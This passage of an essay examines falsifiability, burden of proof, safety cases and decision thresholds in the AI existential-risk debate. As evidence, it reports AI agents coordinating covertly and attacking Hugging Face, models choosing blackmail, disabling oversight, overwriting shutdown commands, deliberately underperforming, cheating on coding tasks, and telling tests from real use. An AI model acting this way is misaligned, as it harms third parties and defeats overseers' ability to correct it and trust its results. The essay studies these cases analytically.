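| Zero Energy | Some AI can break into a well-secured simulated network without human help | No AI can do so | Some AI can do the same to a real company whose staff are defending it |
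| Agentic misalignment | Some models choose blackmail in a fictional situation, without instructions to do so | No model does so | Some models would blackmail a real person in ordinary use |

Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, because that was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. The incident also refutes the claim that every AI in that position would join the attack, since at least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it.

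These cases can't be combined to show that any one AI would disempower humanity. Such an AI would need both the ability to take control and a tendency to try. The Zero Energy result is about ability, and the blackmail result is about what other models tend to do. As with the ship to Mars and the Riemann hypothesis, showing that some AI can do something and that some AI would do it doesn't show that any single AI both can and would. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed both the ability and the tendency to break into computer systems, but that is much less than disempowering humanity.

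### Do the cases support the larger theory?

Yudkowsky and Soares think cases like these support their theory of why superintelligence would kill everyone. The supplement to their book lists six: the blackmail and the lethal choices in Anthropic's scenarios, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT becoming extremely sycophantic after an update, and chatbots driving users to delusion and suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that this is just what one would expect if AIs have "alien drives", and not what one would expect if it were easy to make AIs nice.

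Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviour on the list is rare, and human rather than alien. They point out that Hitler was human and that most chatbots are no more antisemitic than most people. They conclude that the list fits a theory of "human drives" better.

A single case refutes the claim that no AI ever misbehaves in a certain way, however rare such cases are. But Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is about what AIs generally want, so how often they misbehave matters too. That frequency depends on which AIs and situations we count. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, so the 700 that attacked were at most a few per cent of them. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board with other agents for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

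The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. These show that misbehaviour isn't confined to one developer, but not how often it happens. Barnett and colleagues' observation that people rarely catch AIs plotting to kill everyone is also limited evidence, because hardly any everyday conversations give an AI a serious reason or opportunity to do harm.

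A human drive isn't necessarily safe. One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay remarked that a person who became superintelligent would also be very dangerous, since he would want things that other people don't. Barnett and colleagues answer that Yudkowsky and Soares themselves favour making humans more intelligent, and that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept AIs that are morally similar to them. But whether AIs are morally similar to humans is part of the dispute, and the list alone can't settle it.

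The Hugging Face attack, which happened after both sides had published their arguments, doesn't strongly favour either theory of drives. Someone who believes in alien drives can say that the agents cared about their score and ignored what OpenAI wanted. Someone who believes in human drives can say that students who cheat in exams do the same, and that the agents' eagerness to help their peers was very human. The attack is much stronger evidence against the claim that today's training reliably makes AIs behave well, because defenders of that claim should have thought it unlikely that hundreds of agents would join a crime they recognised as wrong.

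### The chimpanzee and the swan

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner adopted a young chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her sign language. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". People were thrilled because she seemed to have invented a name, but she might have been commenting on the water and then on the bird.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts to teach apes language. The ape researchers were strongly motivated to succeed, relied on anecdotes and never specified what would count as language. The psychologist Herb Terrace, initially an enthusiast, recorded every exchange with his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting him. One of Nim's "sentences" consisted of 16 signs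 repeatedly demanding an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming has similar weaknesses and can't yet support strong claims either way about whether current AIs scheme. They don't dismiss the danger, but they want researchers to use fewer anecdotes and more control conditions, and to state clearly what they are testing.

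A single anecdote can verify an existential claim, but only if observers can tell that what they saw has the property in question. Washoe's signs verify that an ape has signed "water" and then "bird" on seeing a swan, but not that an ape has invented a compound word, because that depends on what she meant. Likewise, "some AI has disabled a mechanism for overseeing it" is much easier to verify than "some AI has schemed".

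In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs" and said that nothing else mattered. The models then learned that their developers wanted something different, and some of them disabled the oversight mechanism. This verifies that some models will disable oversight after being told to pursue a goal at all costs. It is less clear whether they were scheming, since they may have been doing what they were told.

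Another experiment is harder to explain as obedience. Models were working through maths problems when they were asked to shut down, and some overwrote the shutdown command even after being explicitly told not to. Common arguments about AI risk predict such resistance, so it is evidence for them. But a model might resist out of a habit of finishing tasks, with no concern for its own survival. Researchers could test this by asking models to shut down when they have nothing left to finish. If the resistance disappeared, habit would be the better explanation.

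The Hugging Face incident avoids one of these weaknesses, because Hugging Face is a real company and nobody had designed the situation to provoke an attack on it. But the evidence about the agents' motives is much weaker than the evidence about their actions. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on what the agents wrote while reasoning, and Summerfield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether such writing reveals how a model reaches its decisions. The investigators also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. And they couldn't run the main model again to test, for example, whether it would have attacked Hugging Face if all the tasks had been possible.

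### What a passed test shows

People who want to use an AI safely usually want a universal statement, such as "this system never attacks computers outside its assignment". If F(s) means that the system does so in situation s, the claim is:

∀s ¬F(s)

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing a program can show that it has bugs, but never that it has none. The exception is a program with so few possible inputs that testers can try them all. A chatbot has far too many for that. Even with a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 words.

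Tests of GPT-6 Astra by the AI Security Institute show how easily a rare failure could escape notice. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the model sometimes attacked simulated software projects outside its assignment. It did so in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%) when its instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they prohibited internet access.

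The clearer instructions helped a lot, but the two remaining failures refute the claim that "the model never does this when internet access is prohibited". A test with fewer runs might well have missed them. If each run has an independent 0.4% chance of failure, 100 runs have a 67% chance of producing no failures.

Even if 500 runs had produced no failures, the testers could have been fairly confident only that the true failure rate was below 0.6%, not that it was zero. At a rate of 0.6%, they would have had about a 5% chance of getting 500 clean runs by luck. A model that fails in 0.6% of tasks and carries out a million a day will fail 6,000 times a day.

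This calculation assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use, and that the model behaves the same way in both. Summerfield and colleagues report that models can tell with high accuracy whether a record comes from a test or a real conversation. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass a million tests and still fail as soon as it was deployed.

A low score on a test of ability doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability, because the model may have had a reason to hide it. In another experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, some models were told that they would not be deployed if they answered more than half of a set of questions correctly. They did worse than models that hadn't been told this.

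Passing a test is still evidence of safety, but passing many easy tests, which an unsafe system would probably pass too, may be weaker evidence than passing a few difficult ones.

### Trillions of zeros and one proof

Mathematicians had the same difficulty with the Riemann hypothesis, a universal statement that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. A single zero off that line would have refuted it. By 2026 computers had checked more than ten trillion zeros and found all of them on the line, but there are infinitely many, so an unchecked zero could still have been off it.

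Mathematics has a real example of this. A standard formula for estimating the number of primes up to a given number gives a slight overestimate in every case anyone has calculated. In 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that it gives an underestimate for some numbers. The smallest of these probably has more than 300 digits, so nobody could have found it by trying one number after another.

Alpöge and Claude's proof covers all the zeros at once. Rubinstein had computers check all 175,187 of its files and confirmed that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, the basic assumptions from which its proofs start. A second, independently written checking program also accepted the proof. Rubinstein also explained why the statements in Lean mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, since a computer can confirm that a statement has been proved without confirming that it is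 the intended one.

It is natural to hope for a similar proof that an AI system is safe. Researchers have already proved some modest results of this kind, for example that no change below a certain size to the pixels of a particular photograph will make a small neural network misclassify it. If B stands for the assumptions of such a proof, what it establishes is:

B → ∀s ¬F(s)

Because an AI system is physical, a proof about it, like the security proof for Diffie–Hellman key exchange, is useful only if its assumptions fit the real world. For example, the computer must run the program as written, and F must cover all the harm people want to avoid. In the photograph example, the proof no longer helps if somebody puts a large sticker on the object before the picture is taken. The Riemann hypothesis doesn't have this problem because its assumptions are about mathematics, and the zeta function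 is exactly what its definition makes it.

Assumptions like these can be false without anyone realising it. Before July 2026, for example, someone could have proved that agents with no way to communicate cannot plan an attack together. The theorem would have been correct, and OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated. But they shared a software installation service that wasn't designed to prevent its users from communicating, and about 1,200 agents used it to exchange messages.

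## What follows for burden of proof, belief and action

People often argue from the logical form of an AI risk claim to a conclusion about what to believe or do, as in "nobody could ever refute that, so I can ignore it". Such arguments need a further premise to connect form with belief or action, and speakers tend to leave it out. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, and the reasoning behind them, from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. The models found at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions.

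### "It is unfalsifiable, so we can dismiss it"

In June 2023 the venture capital firm a16z published an essay by its co-founder Marc Andreessen, who called the position of people who fear that AI will kill everyone "non-scientific". He asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" and complained that the usual answer was "You can't prove it won't happen!" If this is meant as a reason for dismissing the fear, the full argument is:

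1. Nobody can falsify the claim that AI could destroy humanity.
2. People can dismiss any claim that nobody can falsify.
3. So people can dismiss the claim that AI could destroy humanity.

Step 1 is true of most "could" claims, though not of predictions with a deadline. Step 2 is the missing premise, and it is false. "There is a non-white swan" is unfalsifiable but true. Step 2 also leads to contradictions. "Every alignment method fails at some level of capability" and "some method works at every level" are both unfalsifiable, but one of them must be true, so nobody can consistently reject both. If "dismiss" means only "leave out of empirical science", step 2 is close to Popper's own view, but then the conclusion has no bearing on whether the claim is true or whether anyone should prepare for it.

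Andreessen begins his essay by claiming that AI "will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it". The first claim is falsifiable, but only if AI does destroy the world. The second is a possibility statement that nobody can refute, so if unfalsifiable claims deserve dismissal, this one does too.

He also gives a reason that has nothing to do with logical form. AI is not alive and did not evolve by fighting for survival, so in his view it has no goals and will no more decide to kill people than a toaster will. This is the right kind of argument, because it would count heavily against the danger if it were correct. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked towards something nobody had asked them to do, whether or not they wanted it in the way an animal wants food, so a program evidently doesn't have to be alive to do that.

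Andreessen also asks, fairly, how people would know that they were getting into a danger zone. Tests of whether AI systems can break into networks or resist being switched off are part of an answer, but people who warn about AI have not agreed on which results would mean that the danger zone had been reached.

Unfalsifiability does count against a theory when its defenders keep adjusting it to fit whatever happens. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of this, and compare their method to theology. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares develop elaborate theories about ultrapowerful beings that don't exist, and support them with parables and long chains of abstract reasoning. They wouldn't call every wrong theory theological. Belief in a flat Earth, for example, wouldn't qualify, because it is a mistaken interpretation of things people have observed.

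Adjusting a theory is legitimate if its defenders also become less confident. Suppose that years ago someone put the chance of an AI disaster at 30%, with a 15% chance that AI would be openly hostile from the start and cause one, and a 15% chance that it would seem friendly until it was powerful and then cause one. The remaining 70% was the chance that AI would seem friendly and cause no disaster. Friendly chatbots then rule out the first possibility. Of a hundred equally likely futures, 85 remain, and 15 of those end in disaster, so the estimate should fall to about 18%. Someone who switches to the second story and still says 30% has ignored the evidence.

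Critics have adjusted their views too. Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people used to say that human-level AI was not coming, and that it would not kill everyone if it did. Once the evidence changed their minds about the first claim, he said, they kept the second and called the opposing view unfalsifiable. If they were confident in the second claim partly because they thought human-level AI was far away, they should have become less confident.

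Describing many routes to disaster isn't a fault in itself. One reader of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* raised a different objection, that the book describes so many routes that whenever someone blocks one, another appears. Someone replied that an aeroplane can also go wrong in many ways, and that this doesn't make safety engineering unfalsifiable. If four independent routes to disaster each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one disaster is about 34%. Blocking one route reduces it to about 27%. The objection holds only if defenders invent a new route every time they lose one and so keep the total at 34%.

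An unfalsifiable claim is also more suspicious when it is made with great confidence. In the discussion of MIRI's communications strategy, one critic accepted that superintelligence could be dangerous but not that doom was more than 80% likely. Somebody else pointed out that Leonardo da Vinci guessed that humans could fly, because birds do, without knowing what the first aeroplanes would look like. That kind of reasoning is enough to support a claim that something *could* happen. Someone who is confident that an event *will* happen usually knows enough to predict something observable before it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth, for example, can say where it will appear in the sky beforehand. If a forecaster who puts the chance of doom at 95% can offer no similar prediction about AI, that is a reason to doubt the 95%, but not to think that the danger is negligible.

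### "It stands until someone refutes it"

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström coined the word "vulgopopperianism" for another misuse of Popper. A vulgopopperian is moderately familiar with Popper's theory of science and fond of the asymmetry in the white swan example. Whenever two hypotheses compete, he finds some asymmetry that puts nearly all of the burden of proof on the one he dislikes. He takes his preferred hypothesis for granted until someone conclusively proves the other.

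Häggström had in mind a seminar that two colleagues in Gothenburg, Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin, gave in May 2016. They attacked Bostrom's book and Häggström's own *Here Be Dragons* for worrying about superintelligence. All three men agreed that superintelligence is possible in principle, but they disagreed about whether humans could build it within a century or so. Häggström put the choice as follows:

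- **H1:** Superintelligence is hard. Except possibly by extreme luck, human technology cannot achieve it by 2100.
- **H2:** Superintelligence is relatively easy. Human technology can achieve it by 2100 if progress continues unhampered.

Häggström says that Dubhashi and Lappin treated H1 like "all swans are white", taking it to be correct until someone refuted it by building a superintelligence. He says they dismissed all evidence for H2 as showing a "mere logical possibility". For example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil had proposed scanning a human brain and copying its structure onto faster hardware. Häggström reports that they dismissed the whole proposal because of a single potential complication.

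Häggström then imagined a vulgopopperian with the opposite preference. This person argues that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be some definite obstacle that nobody can get around, such as a mathematical proof that the only way to find a superintelligent design is to search an unimaginably large collection one design at a time. Until someone identifies such an obstacle, the vulgopopperian takes H2 to be correct and dismisses arguments for H1 as showing a mere logical possibility. Häggström thinks this view is exactly as arbitrary as the one he heard at the seminar, and that neither hypothesis should start with a special burden of proof.

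The comparison with swans is also weak because neither hypothesis is as easy to refute as "all swans are white". H1 makes an exception for extreme luck, so even a working superintelligence would not strictly contradict it. Reaching 2100 without one would not strictly contradict H2 either, because governments might have hampered progress.

Häggström's account of the seminar comes from one side of the dispute. In *AI Dangers*, Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) also wrote that much of the argument for existential risk rests on mere logical possibility, but they gave evidence that superintelligence was unlikely to arrive soon. They pointed out that faster computer chips do not guarantee equally rapid progress in AI. Recent successes had all been in narrow tasks such as image recognition, and most had needed large amounts of labelled data. As for copying the brain, scientists had mapped essentially all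 the connections in a nematode worm's nervous system by 2006 but still understood little about how its simple brain worked. Dubhashi and Lappin judged the probability of the kind of superintelligence Häggström and Bostrom feared to be "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future".

This is a reasonable way to argue for H1, although some of the evidence is out of date. AI systems are no longer confined to narrow tasks: a single system can now hold a conversation, write software and break into a computer network. Dubhashi and Lappin also wrote that no credible risk assessment was yet possible for AI, unlike climate change and gene editing, which scientists understood well enough to assess the threat. But if nobody could assess the risk from AI, nobody could know that it was exceedingly small. People who say that nobody understands AI systems and also put the chance of catastrophe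 at 99% have a similar problem.

Suppose people did adopt the rule that a falsifiable claim stands until someone refutes it. They would have to accept "no AI will ever disempower humanity". But the thesis that any superintelligence built with today's techniques kills everyone within ten years is also falsifiable, and nobody has refuted it either. Let A stand for "is an advanced AI", U for "is a superintelligence built with today's techniques" and D for "disempowers humanity". Since killing everyone disempowers humanity, the rule would commit people to both of these:

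∀x(Ax → ¬Dx)

∀x(Ux → Dx)

Every superintelligence is an advanced AI, so the two statements together entail ¬∃x Ux. The rule would therefore prove, without any evidence about AI, that nobody will ever build a superintelligence with today's techniques.

Popper preferred falsifiable conjectures as things to test. He thought a bold conjecture is worth testing because it rules out so much, which also makes it less likely to be true. The claim "None of the mushrooms in this wood is poisonous" is falsifiable, and it is unrefuted before anyone has examined the mushrooms, but neither fact is a reason to eat them.

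Popper recommended basing practical decisions on the theory that has survived the best tests. The claim "No AI will ever disempower humanity" has not yet had a severe test. If the 2026 International AI Safety Report is right that existing systems were incapable of taking control, the claim would have survived so far even if more capable systems later refute it.

Critics can defend a burden of proof on other grounds. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls their thesis an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. This argument depends on the thesis being improbable before the evidence is considered. Someone who starts by giving it one chance in a thousand would need evidence 999 times as likely if the thesis is true as if it is false to reach 50%. The principle is sound, but critics have to defend the starting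 figure, because some people find it just as extraordinary that humans would keep control of machines far more capable than themselves.

The review also describes Yudkowsky and Soares as believing that AI research will inevitably produce superintelligence, which will inevitably kill everyone. Their title claims only that everyone dies *if* someone builds superintelligence, and they campaign for a ban that would be pointless if superintelligence were inevitable. The probability that everyone dies if someone builds it is at least as high as the probability that someone builds it and everyone dies. Critics who combine the two claims are therefore asking for more evidence than the title's claim requires.

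Institutions often assign the burden of proof according to how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Criminal courts presume innocence largely because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Regulators make a drug company show that a medicine is safe before selling it, because the company creates the risk and has the data. Neither rule depends on whether the claim is about all cases or only some.

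### "Nobody can prove it safe, so nobody should build it"

Andreessen attributes another bad argument to his opponents. As he tells it, they think that because people like him cannot rule out a future catastrophe, the world must take extreme precautions, possibly including violence. A simple version of the argument is:

1. Nobody can prove that this AI will never cause a disaster.
2. Nobody should do anything unless they can prove that it will never cause a disaster.
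3. So nobody should build this AI.

Observation can't prove that a kettle or a vaccine will never cause a disaster either, so the second step would prohibit those too. It would also prohibit *not* building the AI, since nobody can prove that this will never lead to a disaster, such as a pandemic the AI would have helped stop. Yudkowsky and Soares do not rely on this argument, because they make the much stronger claim that disaster would follow, not just that nobody can rule it out.

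Roman Yampolskiy comes closer to it in an argument that Koçak and colleagues set out premise by premise. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without bugs for a hundred years or more, even though the system would keep changing itself and could store parts of its code elsewhere. A mistake would also leave no second chance. He concludes that guaranteeing permanent safety is impossible.

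The comparison with perpetual motion is weaker than it looks, because a well-tested law rules out perpetual motion, whereas engineers' failure so far to keep complex software free of bugs is only a finite list of cases. Most bugs also don't cause disasters. Even if Yampolskiy is right that nobody can guarantee safety, the probability of failure still matters. A one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster each year adds up to about 10% over a century, while a one-in-a-million risk adds up to about 0.01%. A government could sensibly ban a system with the first risk and allow one with the second, even though neither is guaranteed to be safe.

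According to Herley, precautions accumulate when experts justify them with claims that nobody can refute. Experts can add a precaution whenever someone discovers or merely imagines a new kind of attack, but they never have grounds for removing one, because no observation can show that it is unnecessary. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which someone who says that a measure works has to provide evidence. Here everyone assumes that it works, and nobody can show that it doesn't.

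Passwords are Herley's main example. Experts told people to choose long passwords with special characters, use a different one for every account, never write them down and change them regularly. He found no organisation that supported this advice with evidence of better outcomes. Some of the precautions may still have been useful, but nobody was getting feedback on whether they worked. In a 2017 IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, he said that experts had got a lot wrong about passwords and had taken decades to find out.

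Experts also disagreed about which precautions mattered most. Herley cites a survey in which 231 of them gave very different answers. Most users, faced with a long list in no particular order, seem to have stopped paying attention.

The same could happen with AI. A company might keep its models off the internet, require two people to approve every release and have staff read the models' reasoning, justifying each precaution by saying that a disaster could happen without it. Herley notes that waste matters less when people pay for a precaution once than when they must keep paying. Reading the models' reasoning would be a permanent expense. A ban on superintelligence would also do continuing harm if superintelligence could have cured diseases.

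A precaution is less likely to outlive its usefulness if people decide in advance when to remove it. The ban publicised by the Future of Life Institute would end once there was enough public support and scientific agreement, and people could observe both. But scientists might never agree if some insisted on proof of permanent safety.

Measuring the cost of precautions provides part of the check that Herley found missing. People can usually find out what precautions cost and choose the cheaper of two that seem equally useful. But they cannot tell from the costs whether either is useful, and the costs become irrelevant if someone counts extinction as an infinite loss. Every precaution that reduces the probability of extinction at all then has infinite expected value, so nobody can rank one above another or justify dropping any of them. To compare precautions by expected value, people have to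 treat the loss as finite, however large.

Probabilities let us compare the benefits of precautions. Suppose one precaution would reduce the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%, and another that costs the same would reduce it from 1% to 0.9%. The first reduces the risk by ten times as much. Such figures are partly guesswork, but Herley points out that experts who refuse to estimate probabilities still guess which assumptions are most plausible. If they write down their estimates, other people can at least criticise those estimates.

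For common failures, people can use claims with a time limit. A company might predict that requiring staff to approve an agent's commands will halve unauthorised actions within a year, and drop the rule if it doesn't. In the tests of GPT-6 Astra, an instruction prohibiting internet access made attacks outside the model's assignment much rarer, so this precaution has a measured benefit.

Rare disasters are much harder to study this way. Herley estimates that if an attack affects one user in a million each year, researchers would probably need to observe millions of users for several years to find out whether a defence works. Nobody can observe millions of worlds to test whether a precaution prevents AI takeovers. People have to judge such precautions by their effect on smaller failures, and it is uncertain whether those failures resemble a takeover.

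Arguments for removing precautions need the same checks. "AI will eventually cure every disease" has no time limit, so no delay can refute it. Someone who opposes every safety rule on that basis is no more open to correction than someone who supports every rule because "a disaster could happen".

### "The builders should state the testable claim"

A developer who wants to release an AI system can claim that it is safe for a particular use in a particular setting, which is easier to test than "AI could disempower humanity" or "no AI ever will". Engineers call a documented argument for such a claim a safety case. Under a definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a safety case must show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries, including healthcare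 and high-rise building, have since adopted them.

The application and the environment set limits to what the developer claims. Let K stand for "is a situation in which the agreed customers use the system for the agreed purpose before the end of 2027", and F for "is a situation in which the system causes serious harm". The claim is:

∀s(Ks → ¬Fs)

This is a universal statement about a bounded set of situations, so one harmful incident within the limits would refute it. A complete record at the end of 2027 could also verify it, just as measuring everyone now living could verify Popper's statement about human height. But that record won't exist when the developer has to decide whether to release the system, so the developer needs an argument instead.

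In practice the claim is often weaker. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines a safety case as asserting that a system is "acceptably safe", which may mean that serious incidents are rare. Suppose a developer claims that a system will average no more than one serious incident per million tasks. Ten incidents in the first million tasks would not strictly contradict this. But if the incidents were independent and the claim were true, the chance of ten or more would be at most about one in nine million, so people should reject the claim. This method would not work for a disaster that can happen only once.

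Critics can sometimes challenge a safety argument without waiting for an incident, by looking for what engineers call a defeater, a finding that undermines a step in the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists defeaters for an example in which a company, RobotCorp, must show that its AI is safe. RobotCorp argues partly that the AI cannot do certain dangerous things, and partly that the company's control mechanisms would stop the AI if it tried.

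One listed defeater is that two of RobotCorp's claims about inability rest on the same testing method. If two independent tests each had a 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability, the chance that both missed it would be 1%. If both used the same flawed method, it could be as high as 10%. However, an open defeater, meaning one that nobody has yet answered, does not show that the safety case will fail. Many of the open defeaters listed would defeat an argument from inability alone, but they matter less here because RobotCorp relies heavily on control.

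A successful defeater removes a reason for thinking that a system is safe, which may be enough to delay a release, but it does not show that the system is dangerous. A safety case for OpenAI's hacking tests, for instance, might have relied on the agents being isolated from one another. An engineer who noticed the flaw in the shared software service before the agents did would have defeated that argument with almost no effort.

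Popper valued criticism partly because it lets people's mistaken theories die in their place. When a laboratory experiment refutes a hypothesis, scientists can discard the hypothesis, repeat the experiment and try something else. An AI that disempowered humanity would refute its developer's safety case just as conclusively, but humans would no longer be able to correct the mistake.

Barnett and colleagues point out that people made cars, planes and electricity safer by using them, noticing problems and fixing them. They think the same could work for AI, and compare developing it to genetically engineering humans to be smarter. After many generations, the enhanced humans could easily defeat everyone else, but people would have plenty of time to notice problems before then. S.K. replies that enhanced humans would keep most human instincts. One of them could not wipe out humanity and rebuild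 civilisation alone, and a group would first have to communicate and agree, which AIs might do far better.

Trial and error works as long as people survive the errors. A developer can start with a safety case for a small trial in which a failure would do little harm, and widen the limits if the trial goes well. But each wider claim covers situations that the earlier trials did not test. If the next system would be able to defeat humanity, critics must find any fatal flaw in its safety case before the developer builds it.

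Developers can state a testable claim, but to conclude that they should, we also need the premise that people who impose a risk on others owe them a justification. Many people accept this premise for medicines and nuclear power stations, and it seems just as reasonable for AI.

Both sides could still evade the test. After an accident, a developer might say that the customer used the system for the wrong purpose, which would be like denying that a black swan is a swan. To prevent this, the safety case has to state its limits clearly beforehand. Opponents of a release should likewise say what safety case they would accept. If no evidence could satisfy them, they are demanding a proof of permanent safety, which nobody can give for anything.

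### Probabilities and stakes

A government that has to decide whether to allow an AI system needs to know how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. Suppose officials think that a disaster would be 99 times as bad as a success would be good, and want the best result on average. If *p* is the probability of disaster, they should allow the system only if

(1 − *p*) × 1 > *p* × 99,

which means that *p* must be below 1%. An official who puts *p* at 10% should refuse permission, and one who puts it at 0.1% should grant it, even if they agree about the logical form of every claim in the debate. If a disaster would be 9,999 times as bad as a success would be good, the threshold falls to 0.01%.

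In the podcast interviews, Koçak and colleagues found that disagreements about existential risk came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about causes. Yann LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. The analysis covers only what guests said on one podcast, but an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months also found that the experts' disagreement was not mainly moral.

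One of LeCun's reasons is that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. The claim that every future breakthrough will have a countermeasure is an all-and-some statement, which nobody can refute because a missing countermeasure may still appear. A countermeasure that arrives after a takeover may be useless, so officials would need to know how long he expects countermeasures to take.

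Officials who decline to estimate *p* because they think the future of AI is too uncertain still have to allow the system or refuse it, and by allowing it they act as if *p* were below the threshold. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, describes the common mistake of arguing that since nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. It would be just as bad to conclude from the same uncertainty that everyone is doomed.

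People who agree on the probability of disaster still need to know how much each possible action would change it before they can decide what to do. In one forum discussion, somebody imagined a person who is exceptionally good at preventing biological disasters. If he works on biosecurity, there is a 6% chance of an AI disaster and a 5% chance of a biological one. If he works on AI safety, the chance of an AI disaster falls only to 5.9%, while the chance of a biological one is 20%. He should work on biosecurity, which gives humanity an 89% chance of avoiding both disasters instead of 74.1%. Likewise, a government considering a ban on superintelligence has to compare the chance of disaster without the ban to the chance with it, including the chance that someone builds a superintelligence in secret despite the ban.
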